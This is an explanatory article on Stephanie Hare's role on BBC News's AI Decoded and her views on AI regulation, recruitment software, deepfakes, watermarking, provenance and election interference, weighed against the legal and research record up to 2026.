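# Stephanie Hare on the BBC News programme AI Decoded

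## How AI Decoded began and what Stephanie Hare does on it

AI Decoded is a BBC News television programme about artificial intelligence. It began as a weekly segment of The Context, the channel's evening news programme, and has had its own half-hour slot since April 2025. Christian Fraser, one of The Context's presenters, chairs it. Stephanie Hare, a researcher and author, started on it as a studio commentator and had become its co-host by November 2025.

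### Hare's career and her book

Hare studied French and history before she moved into technology. She took her first degree at the University of Illinois, with a year at the Sorbonne in Paris, and then a master's and a doctorate at the London School of Economics, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Dr Stephanie Hare*. Her master's was in the theory and history of international relations (Everyone TV's *Stephanie Hare*, 2021). According to Champions Speakers' *Stephanie Hare*, she joined the consulting firm Accenture in 2000, Oxford Analytica, which sells political and economic analysis, in 2010, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company with large government contracts, in 2015. She returned to Accenture in 2017 as a principal director and soon afterwards began working for herself.

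Her book, *Technology Is Not Neutral: A Short Guide to Technology Ethics*, came out in February 2022. Her central claim is that the people who fund, build and use a tool help decide, through their choices, who gains from it and who gets hurt, so they cannot shed responsibility by calling the tool neutral. While writing the book, she kept one question on a card on her desk: how to maximise a technology's benefits and minimise its harms. She described this to the podcast host Jon Krohn in 2025, in SuperDataScience's *Global Issues Accelerated by AI (with Solutions), feat. Stephanie Hare*. By "technology" she means any tool or process, including manufacturing methods. Her opening case is the decision by one executive, Jack Dorsey, to remove Donald Trump from Twitter after the storming of the US Capitol.

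Hare also likes the idea of a Hippocratic oath for technologists. Krohn doubted that an international oath was practical and asked about enforceable checkpoints. Hare replied that she liked the oath because nobody enforces it. It marks entry into a profession, as codes of ethics do for lawyers and civil servants, and she did not want people to need a licence to write code. She thought "First, do no harm" was a fitting start but found the question on her card more realistic, because almost anything will cause some harm and people should choose that harm knowingly. This relies heavily on the conscience of the people building the technology, and Krohn raised the worry that technology companies tend to put profit first. Hare agreed that this was true of companies and of plenty of people, but thought many inventors start from a problem they want to solve.

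By 2025 she was calling the book a "historical artifact". It was published before generative AI became popular and covers neither that nor climate, and it discusses AI in general only briefly. She had discussed a new chapter with her publisher but thought it was too soon to write one. Her broadcasts and talks are therefore the place to find her views on generative AI.

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train them on very large collections of examples. A text model learns to predict the next fragment of a passage, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text so far. Many image and video models learn to remove noise from pictures. Given a description, they start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video matching the description appears. Both methods produce new material that resembles the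 training examples, but neither basic procedure guarantees that the material is true.

A deepfake is a synthetic image, sound or video that passes for a recording of a real person or event. Its maker may put one person's face on another's body, alter the lips in genuine footage to fit new words, or clone a voice from a sample of speech. An app that lets a family talk to an openly artificial copy of a dead relative may use much the same methods, but the result is not a deepfake in this sense if nobody takes it for a recording. AI Decoded has covered both deepfakes and apps of this kind.

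### From segment to series

The segment was on air by Thursday 4 January 2024 and may well be older. Champions Speakers' *Priya Lakhani* dates Lakhani's work as another of the programme's regular experts to 2023, which would put the start within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

AI Decoded began as a short item and grew during 2024 into a half-hour programme on Thursdays, which Fraser (2024), in *Technology For Good?*, described as a weekly appointment on BBC News. He noted that only a small minority of people work on or with AI, and said the programme aimed to break down some of the barriers and introduce viewers to new ways of using the technology. That aim is more optimistic than Hare's book would suggest, and it helps to explain why so many editions feature a product or a laboratory.

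The separate series opened on 27 April 2025 with an edition on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese appears to understand it by following a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. TheTVDB's online episode list for *AI Decoded* has 22 editions between that date and 20 December 2025, which is fewer than "weekly" implies over about 35 weeks. It has none between 5 July and 20 September, though it may be missing some editions. It also gives two for 5 July, one of which could be a mistake.

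The first two editions of the series aired on Sundays and the later ones on Saturdays, several of them before 07:00. By June 2026, the BBC was showing new editions at 13:30 on Saturdays and repeating them on Sundays, according to the schedule page *AI Decoded*. The page lists earlier editions as 26 minutes long.

The programme is most likely still running in late 2026, but the dated evidence stops at the beginning of August. TV Guide's *AI Decoded* page lists a showing at 1.30am on Thursday 2 July 2026. A programme database's entry of the same name gives 1 August 2026 as the last air date, counts 38 episodes and marks the series as returning. The database is a weak source, though 1 August is a Saturday, when new editions normally appear. A lack of episodes in August would not be strong evidence that the programme had ended, since the 2025 run also had a long summer gap.

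Hare's own last dated credit is earlier, for the edition of 7 February 2026, on predicting cancer. London Speaker Bureau's *Dr Stephanie Hare* still listed her as co-presenter in December 2026, which suggests that she had not left, but agencies are slow to remove a BBC programme from a speaker's profile.

Few audience figures are available. Fraser wrote in 2024 that "millions of viewers" were watching on YouTube, but he was promoting his own programme and gave no period or count for any single edition. YouTube counts views, so a person who watches ten editions is counted ten times. The claim is plausible for a popular channel, but it doesn't show how many people saw Hare on a particular evening.

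### How an edition works

A typical edition starts with a round-up of AI stories in the press, followed by a filmed report or a demonstration. A studio discussion takes up the rest. In September 2025, the team spoke to National Health Service doctors who had developed an AI stethoscope that can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds. Two weeks later they visited Google DeepMind's robotics laboratory. A report, a presenter and several guests share 26 minutes, so nobody speaks for long, and Hare's short answers on air may leave out qualifications she might add in print.

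As presenter, Fraser sets the theme, brings in the guests and asks most of the questions. Marc Cieslak, the BBC's AI correspondent, makes filmed reports. Priya Lakhani is the founder and chief executive of CENTURY Tech, a company that helps schools use AI, and JLA's *Priya Lakhani* lists her as part of the AI Decoded team. Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, appears as a commentator. Because she sells AI to schools, Lakhani is closer to the AI industry than Hare, who makes her living by writing, speaking and advising.

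However, Hare has consulted or presented events for organisations including Google, Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, according to London Speaker Bureau. Viewers may want to know this when weighing her comments on Google, though a conference fee is not evidence that she softens her opinions.

According to Fraser, the programme covered defence, health, climate, trade, robotics, regulation and generative AI in 2024. Some editions followed the news closely, such as one in May on GPT-4o, OpenAI's new model that could hold a spoken conversation. Others covered more unusual subjects, such as one in November on whether people should be kind to machines. Hare did not appear in either of those two editions.

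The 2025 series focused more on conflict and danger. Of the 22 editions that TheTVDB lists, four dealt with drones or the rivalry between the United States and China, and five with superintelligence, human-level AI or the case for restraining them. One of those five was a conversation between Stephen Fry and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern AI and now warns about it. The rest covered travel, work, schools, medicine, ageing, copyright, Google's changes to search, hackers hijacking AI agents and the chance that the investment boom would end badly.

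In January 2026 James Muldoon discussed *Love Machines*, a book about relationships with AI, and the economist Yanis Varoufakis searched for the hundreds of deepfakes of himself online. The cancer edition followed in February, with Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By June the programme had returned to the subject of money with an edition called "The Great AI Gold Rush".

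### From commentator to co-host

Hare's title has changed several times. In January 2024 she was the only commentator in the studio, where she explained and judged the stories the presenter put to her. That autumn the programme called her both a "regular commentator" and an AI presenter, and she also worked as a reporter. In June 2025 she was introduced as a "regular contributor", which may only reflect the writer's usual wording rather than a demotion. By November 2025 she was co-host. The description of the February 2026 edition, reproduced in MIT Jameel Clinic's *One Survivor’s AI Breakthrough Predicts Cancer Years Ahead*, lists Fraser as "presenter", Hare as "co-host" and Cieslak as the AI correspondent.

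People outside the BBC have used the titles more loosely. The Law Society of Scotland says Hare "co-presents" the programme, and Krohn introduced her the same way. London Speaker Bureau uses both "co-presenter" and "co-host" on a single page. The Speakers Agency's *Priya Lakhani AI keynote speaker* calls Lakhani a co-host as well. Finastra's *Dr. Stephanie Hare* gives Hare a lesser title, "regular guest expert" on The Context's AI segment. This is probably more accurate for its time, as it fits what she was doing in January 2024.

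Cyber Security Speakers' *Dr. Stephanie Hare* dates her co-presenting to 2022, which is almost certainly wrong. The earliest hint of the segment is from 2023, and the earliest firm date is January 2024, when Hare was still commenting rather than presenting. The agency's list also gives 2022 for her book, on the line directly above, and the agency may have repeated that year by mistake.

### Reading the record

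Hare's titles affect how much of what she says counts as opinion. A commentator gives her own views, but a co-host also asks questions, moves the discussion along and puts the opposing case to guests, none of which commits her to a view. If she asks a guest whether AI will destroy jobs, she may believe it will, doubt it or just want a lively answer. Her replies to Fraser in early 2024 are therefore better evidence of her views than her questions to guests in late 2025.

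Under the BBC's 2019 Editorial Guidelines, viewers should also not be able to tell what a news presenter personally thinks about public policy or other controversial subjects, although presenters may offer professional judgements based on evidence. Outside contributors may argue a case, but producers should not assume that academics or researchers are unbiased, and should tell viewers about any relevant affiliations. Hare has appeared both as a commentator and as a presenter. She could recommend a law outright as a visiting commentator in 2024, but would have had more reason to put the same idea as a question when she was co-hosting. How the BBC classed her at each stage is not public, so a milder tone in the later editions could reflect her role as easily as a change of mind.

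Only some editions have transcripts, and the software that produced them did not label the speakers. It also misspells Hare's surname as "hair", "Hayer" or "Eyre", so a search for her name can miss an edition in which she speaks throughout. Attributions are safest where Fraser addresses her by name and an answer follows, or where the speaker mentions something that only Hare would, such as her book. In a fast exchange between three or four people, the text alone is sometimes not enough to identify who made a remark.

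Speaker labels do not entirely solve this problem. SuperDataScience's transcript of Hare's talk with Krohn has them, but it puts Krohn's introduction of her under her name. In that introduction he calls AI Decoded "a wonderful BBC television program", so a reader who trusted the labels would think Hare was praising her own programme.

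## Hare on regulation and who is responsible for AI harm

Hare made her plainest statements about regulation in the first weeks of 2024, when she was the studio commentator and gave her own views. When discussing chatbots, she applied her book's argument about responsibility, and she wanted governments to legislate without waiting for the rest of the world.

### The extremist chatbots and the people behind them

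On 4 January 2024 the programme discussed Character.AI, an American service where users make chatbots that talk as a chosen character. Some users had made bots that imitated extremist groups. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, had tried several, and one that posed as an Islamic State leader attempted to recruit him. Hall pointed out that only a human can commit a terrorism offence, so it was hard to identify anyone who had broken the law.

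Hare said that the people who write, train and fund a system remain answerable for it. She was more cautious about the remedy, because a law against "radicalising" chatbots could catch legitimate protest. "Radicalising" is hard to define because it depends on somebody's judgement about which opinions are too extreme, whereas an offence of inviting support for a banned organisation refers to a list that anyone can check.

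In her 2025 interview for SuperDataScience, Hare compared technology to a fork, saying that governments should leave forks alone and forbid people to stab each other with them. On its own, this comparison seems to shift the blame to the user. Users had set up the extremist bots on Character.AI, but a chatbot, unlike a fork, composes the recruiting speech itself, including sentences its user never thought of. Hare's other examples in the interview, aircraft and baby carriers for cars, fit a chatbot better. These products have to meet safety standards, and she described regulation as a way to hold people to account when they fail to meet them. The two ideas are compatible if standards apply to products that the public has to trust and bans apply to particular harmful uses.

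American courts soon had to consider who was responsible, although the cases concerned self-harm rather than extremism. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its bots. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired them. The defendants were therefore close to those Hare had listed as responsible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the bot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided how to divide the blame.

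Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). The bankruptcy exposes a weakness in relying on liability after the event, though it doesn't prove that the lawsuits ruined the company. Anyone with an unpaid claim against an insolvent company has to share what is left with its other creditors. That is a practical reason for keeping funders on the list, since they may still have money after the maker becomes insolvent.

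### Imperfect law now, or a global framework later

Hare preferred imperfect national or regional law to waiting for a global framework. A global framework is attractive because a chatbot made in California is available in Leeds the same day. National or regional laws would leave gaps between jurisdictions but provide enforceable rules sooner.

She returned to the subject in the edition on trading bots, which almost certainly aired on 1 February 2024, a Thursday, the programme's usual day. Sky News published one of the stories she discussed, about a make-up artist, that day as *'I thought I was going mad'* (Nachiappan, 2024). Bdaily's *UK's Investment Association warns of ‘trading bot’ risk to investors* (2024) covered another, a BBC article, the same day. The edition could have aired a week later, but that is less likely because it was a round-up of fresh stories.

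In that edition, Hare rated the EU AI Act above an AI convention that the Council of Europe was negotiating. She expected the negotiators to weaken the convention to suit the United States.

The EU AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly. It bans a short list of practices, imposes heavier duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and its AI convention binds only the governments that ratify it.

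When Hare spoke, the treaty talks had just stalled. At a meeting on 23–26 January, the United States led an effort to limit the treaty to public bodies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies.

Some of the dilution had already happened. The first public draft, from June 2022, covered both public and private bodies and gave individuals specific rights, including a right to human review. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the drafts and found that the direct coverage of companies and most of those rights had been removed by July 2023.

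The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, kept the compromise. A government must apply the convention to its own use of AI and to private bodies acting on its behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI, but it may choose how. It need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security, and the convention does not cover defence at all. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

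Hare was therefore right about the direction. The American role is harder to prove because, as Stoyanova points out, the governments' negotiating positions are confidential. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* identifies the United States and the European Commission as the dominant parties in the talks. Together with the January threat, this makes American pressure a likely cause of the compromise, though four other governments applied the same pressure. Stoyanova also argues that the convention's general wording and lack of fixed risk categories don't necessarily make its obligations less robust, and that its principles could guide human rights law as it develops.

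So far, few governments have taken on those obligations. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and the United States had signed on the first day. But the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and in October 2026 it was still the only one listed in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so even under the convention, companies' obligations in the EU would come mainly from the Act.

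The timing also supports Hare. The Council of Europe's ministers first asked for a feasibility study in May 2019, and more than seven years later their treaty is not in force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans applied in February 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Further amendments widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

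### The make-up artist and the body-language score

Hare's most concrete example of why rules matter was Anthea Mairoudhiou, a make-up artist who said she lost her job after recruitment software marked her down for her body language. Hare called this kind of scoring "complete pseudoscience".

The case was already public before February 2024. Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022) describes how MAC, an Estée Lauder brand, made staff reapply for their jobs and sit a video interview. Recruiting software from HireVue assessed the content of their answers and their expressions, and compared the results with other data on their job performance. Three women lost their jobs, though none had been warned about her work. Nobody could tell them why they had failed. They settled with Estée Lauder out of court.

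Estée Lauder, by contrast, said that facial recognition made up 0.25% of the overall assessment and that people made the decisions using performance data. If that figure is right and covers everything the software took from the video image, the women's expressions can hardly have been why they lost their jobs. But the figure doesn't make the method valid, or explain why the company could not give the women the reason that Hare's idea of responsibility would require.

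HireVue stopped using visual analysis in 2020, four years before Hare discussed the case. It said that software had become better at analysing language, so the images no longer added much. Its chief executive also said the visual analysis was not worth the public concern it caused. Neither explanation was an admission that the method had never worked.

The research mostly supports Hare. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed studies of whether faces reveal feelings. It found that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but that they often don't, and that people also scowl for other reasons. "Complete" is therefore a little strong, since a face carries some information, though far too little to justify a decision about one person's job. Job interviews are a particularly poor place to read faces because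 candidates are nervous and performing.

The EU AI Act now bans most emotion recognition at work. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. The ban includes software that infers emotions from facial expressions, body postures or movements, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). It applies to employers as well as software makers, and covers everything from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

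Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that medical and safety uses are exempt from the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists other systems outside the ban, including those that infer emotions from written text, those that detect pain or fatigue, and those that call centres use on customers rather than staff.

The ban may not cover software of the kind MAC used. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body. A vendor could argue that its product infers neither and only finds a statistical link between certain movements and good sales figures. Such a product could be just as unscientific, but it would probably fall under the rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, rather than the ban.

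Those rules have been delayed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start six days later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Hare was right that the Act mattered, but its main protections for job applicants are still a year away, nearly three years after she praised it.

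None of this covers an employer hiring in Britain, where the law has moved the other way. Since February 2026 organisations have had more freedom to let software make important decisions about people without human involvement, as lawyers at Skadden explained that April. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as biometric data. Employers must also tell applicants about the automated decision, hear their views, offer meaningful human review and let them challenge the result. However, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers, it found that many did not realise they were making automated decisions and so had not put the safeguards in place. This is a problem for Hare's principle as well as for the law, because an employer is unlikely to take responsibility for a decision it doesn't know its software has made.

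### Pension funds and trading bots

The BBC's *Could AI 'trading bots' transform the world of investing?* gave the edition its main subject. Almost one in three American investors in a 2023 survey were happy to let a bot make all their decisions. According to the article, the simpler AI that investment banks have used since the early 1980s did not predict the credit crisis. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University warned that generative AI's errors are hard to spot without close oversight.

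Hare thought pension funds should not use generative AI until the rules are clear. This is sensible caution with other people's retirement money, but clear rules can settle who pays for a bad decision without making the decision any better. In the same article, John Allan of the Investment Association, the trade body for British investment managers, set a different test, that AI should first prove itself over the very long term. The BBC noted that his members' jobs are at stake, but his test does address whether AI works.

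Her advice also leaves a fund waiting for rules that may not come. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not choosing investments. A fund might also use generative AI for modest tasks such as summarising company reports, and a complete halt seems excessive when a person checks the result.

### Innovation, small firms and self-regulation

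Hare argued on air that rules can create a market, rejecting the idea that regulation only holds business back. As she told SuperDataScience, people board aircraft and accept treatment from doctors partly because somebody has set a standard and enforces it. Similarly, a hospital or a bank may be more willing to buy an AI system if it can check that the product meets a known standard.

That argument depends on the standard being available in time, and the EU's was not. The Commission's original plan for the delay tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and other compliance tools, though the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. For two years companies knew that heavy duties were coming but not exactly how to meet them, and that uncertainty is more likely to deter buyers than to create a market.

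Priya Lakhani brought up the burden of regulation on small firms. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and paperwork over millions of customers, while a small one may have to take engineers off the product to do the same work. Strict rules can therefore protect the large companies that people most want to restrain. Lakhani runs an AI company, so she has experience of the problem and an interest in lighter rules. EU legislators accepted some of this argument. The Act already gave small firms simpler treatment, for example when regulators set fines, and by April 2026 both the Council and the Parliament had backed extending this treatment to somewhat larger firms, according to Skadden.

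On 24 October 2024, in a discussion of Donald Trump and AI shortly before the US presidential election, Miles Taylor raised the possibility of companies regulating themselves, and Hare asked him whether business needs clear rules. Her question fits what she told Krohn a year later, that regulation should be as light as possible and the remaining rules should be clear and easy to enforce.

Both of her own examples are relevant to self-regulation. HireVue gave up visual analysis about five years before the EU ban, partly because the public disliked it, so a company can act faster than a legislature when its reputation suffers. But Character.AI's terms of service already prohibited extremism when Hall found the Islamic State bot. Such a rule does little if the company doesn't enforce it, and outsiders have few ways to make it do so.

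On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump kept a promise to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Clearly worded rules are of limited use to a company planning years ahead if the next government can discard them. Businesses that had prepared for Biden's order suddenly no longer had to follow it, much as European employers saw their rules change six days before the deadline.

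Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, weighed economic growth against systemic risk, the danger that a failure spreads through a whole economy or society. Leahy has campaigned for strict limits on the most powerful systems, so he does not see the trade-off as a reason to leave companies alone. Systemic risk is a harder test for Hare's approach than the complaints about cost. Her fork example works because, as she told Krohn, everyone can see whether a stabbing has happened. But if hundreds of pension funds relied on a few similar models, they could all sell the same shares on the same morning even if each fund obeyed every rule.

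## Hare on deepfakes, elections and trustworthy news

Hare discussed election deepfakes on AI Decoded twice in the weeks before the November 2024 US presidential election. The earlier edition covered Russian, Iranian and Chinese interference. It probably aired on Thursday 19 September, because it treated California's new laws on election deepfakes as that week's news, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed them that Tuesday (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024).

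Hare said that fakes, especially audio, were getting harder to detect. Research supports her on audio. In 2023 researchers at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested newer voice-cloning software in 2025, and their listeners mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. On the telephone, people also have no lips or background to check, and the line removes some of the detail where software might find a flaw.

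Foreign campaigns that month relied less on such technology than her warning might suggest. On 17 September Microsoft reported that a Russian group had spread a video in which an actor falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run accident. The group used a website made to look like that of a San Francisco television station, but did not need a deepfake of Harris. American intelligence officials said a few days later that AI was speeding up foreign influence campaigns but had not yet revolutionised them.

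### What a watermark can prove

Hare called watermarking a good start that would need constant updating. Among the programme's other guests, Miles Taylor preferred provenance and detection. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, showed that detection makes mistakes. Connor Leahy argued that only trusted institutions and changed business incentives would help.

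To watermark pictures, the company running an image generator chooses a secret key that sets a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. The software builds this pattern into each picture, and a detector with the same key can look for it. Suppose the detector checks 200 places, and an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching the pattern at each one. It will match at about 100 places, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, and fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked pictures would match that often by luck. Watermarks for sound and video use the same principle, and a text generator can create a pattern by favouring certain words.

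The detector doesn't need a perfect match, so the mark can survive some cropping and compression. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that it often doesn't survive when an attacker adds noise to the picture and uses another AI model to redraw it. Developers respond with stronger marks, so Hare was right about the updating. But an update doesn't change pictures already in circulation, and many people run free image models on their own computers with no watermark. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real.

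Even a working watermark may not stop people from sharing fake content. In January 2026 a made-up transcript of a row between the politician Nigel Farage and the BBC presenter Laura Kuenssberg spread widely on Facebook. The pictures with it carried an AI watermark (Full Fact, *Fake transcript of Farage-Kuenssberg clash shared online*, 2026), but people shared one of the posts hundreds of times.

If 19 September is the right date, California adopted a watermarking law on the day Hare spoke, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). The law requires companies with very popular generators to embed a hidden mark and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. Legislators later postponed its start to 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

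### Beef, paintings and signed photographs

Hare compared provenance to tracing beef or a painting. A buyer can follow the meat back to a farm, or the painting back through its owners to the artist's studio, and doesn't have to judge either by its looks.

For a photograph, the camera first calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a private key stored inside the camera. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program adds its own signed record and links it to the camera's. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures with the matching public keys and displays the history. The main standard for this is C2PA, which the BBC and other organisations set up in 2021.

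Hare's comparison also helps explain how provenance fails. In the 1980s and 1990s the British fraudster John Drewe planted false papers in museum archives so that new forgeries would seem to have a respectable past. A digital signature makes it much harder to tamper with a record afterwards, but the first entry can still mislead. Someone can use a camera that signs its pictures correctly to photograph a fake on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken.

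The comparison with beef overstates how much a missing record reveals about a photograph. British law requires a passport for every cow, so an animal without papers is suspicious. But most genuine photographs have no signed record, and a screenshot loses any record the original had. Many social media sites also remove the records when people upload files. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a description they had to open. The publication Indicator tried the same thing with 516 posts that year, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them.

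California has also tried to deal with this. From January 2027, its law will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and forbid them from knowingly removing it. As of 2026, the provenance standard is fairly mature, but most viewers never see it in use.

### The Messi photograph

Detection doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made the picture, which makes it attractive for catching people who want to deceive. Developers train a model on many real and synthetic images until it picks up statistical differences between them, for example in the fine grain. The detector then scores each new picture, and its operator decides how high a score counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine pictures.

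The programme's example of such an error was a genuine photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi that was misidentified as fake. Mistakes like this would matter even with a good detector, because most photographs are real. Suppose a news desk receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, and its detector is right 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine pictures, so more than four in five of the pictures it flags will be genuine.

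Actual detectors often do worse, especially on fakes from generators that were not in their training data. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. Compared with older tests, the detectors' scores on a standard measure fell by about half for video and almost as much for audio and images. Commercial products did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Detectors have improved since, but so have generators, and neither has a lasting advantage.

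Wrongly labelling real evidence as fake also helps anyone who wants to deny it. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a Harris crowd in Detroit was AI-made. A detector that made the Messi mistake with that photograph would have supported his claim. Taylor's combination of provenance and detection is still sensible for a newsroom, where staff can ring the photographer if a score looks suspicious. It is much less suitable for automatically judging everything people post.

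### Keeping people from voting

On 24 October 2024 Hare argued that the main danger of fakes in a polarised electorate was that they would stop people from voting, rather than change their minds. Someone who hates the other candidate will not switch sides because of a video, but might stay at home after hearing that the polling station has closed. Keeping people at home may be easier than changing their minds, but it has to reach more people to have the same effect, because a voter who stays at home changes the margin between two candidates by one vote, while a voter who switches changes it by two.

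Good evidence supports the first half of her argument. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Several of the clearest fakes of 2024 were about turnout. In January, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November instead of using them in the primary. On election day, the FBI disowned a fabricated video in its name that told Americans to "vote remotely" because of a terrorist threat at polling stations.

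Methods that did not require AI also disrupted voting that day. Hoax bomb threats, many from Russian email domains, briefly closed some polling stations in Georgia.

Later research suggests that persuasion by AI is more dangerous than Hare allowed. In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Harris had moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for an experiment, and few voters would sit through such a conversation with the other side. But Hare was talking about fakes, and a chatbot can persuade individual voters without faking anything.

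Studies of the 2024 elections found less damage than many had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in half of them. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Some of the material was ordinary political mockery, such as the memes about rivals in India that WBUR's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* mentions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, though it lacked the data to rule out an effect. None of these studies measured how many people didn't vote because of a fake, so Hare's ranking of the dangers is plausible but unproven.

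She also asked what penalties existed. Dozens of American states already regulated AI-generated media in campaigns, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs three bills curbing AI use in political campaigns* (2024). Four weeks earlier, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone calls, had fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it.

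An older prosecution also failed. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted pictures telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Mackey made his posts without AI, but they are almost exactly what Hare was worried about.

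### California's laws in court

California's law against distributing election deepfakes, AB 2839, was already in trouble when Hare asked her question. It covered mailers, robocalls and video advertisements, according to the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's *Governor Signs AB 2839 into Law, Enacting Protections Against Deceptive Election-Related Deepfakes* (2024). It applied from 120 days before an election until 60 days after, and courts could impose civil penalties, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws to crack down on election deepfakes* (2024).

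Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. His video, which he had labelled as parody, used a cloned voice to make Harris call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". On 2 October, three weeks before Hare's edition, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He left in place for the time being a rule that audio fakes must include a spoken disclosure.

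Mendez struck down the whole law in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. He accepted that California had a compelling reason to act and that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting, but he objected that the law went much too far. It punished fakes that were merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, and it allowed almost anyone who received a fake to sue. It also applied to fakes that hurt a candidate but not to fakes that flattered one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

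Mendez thought fact-checking and counter-speech might work instead, and cited evidence about Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The state's expert replied that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The expert has a point about the last day of a campaign, when a correction may arrive after the polls close.

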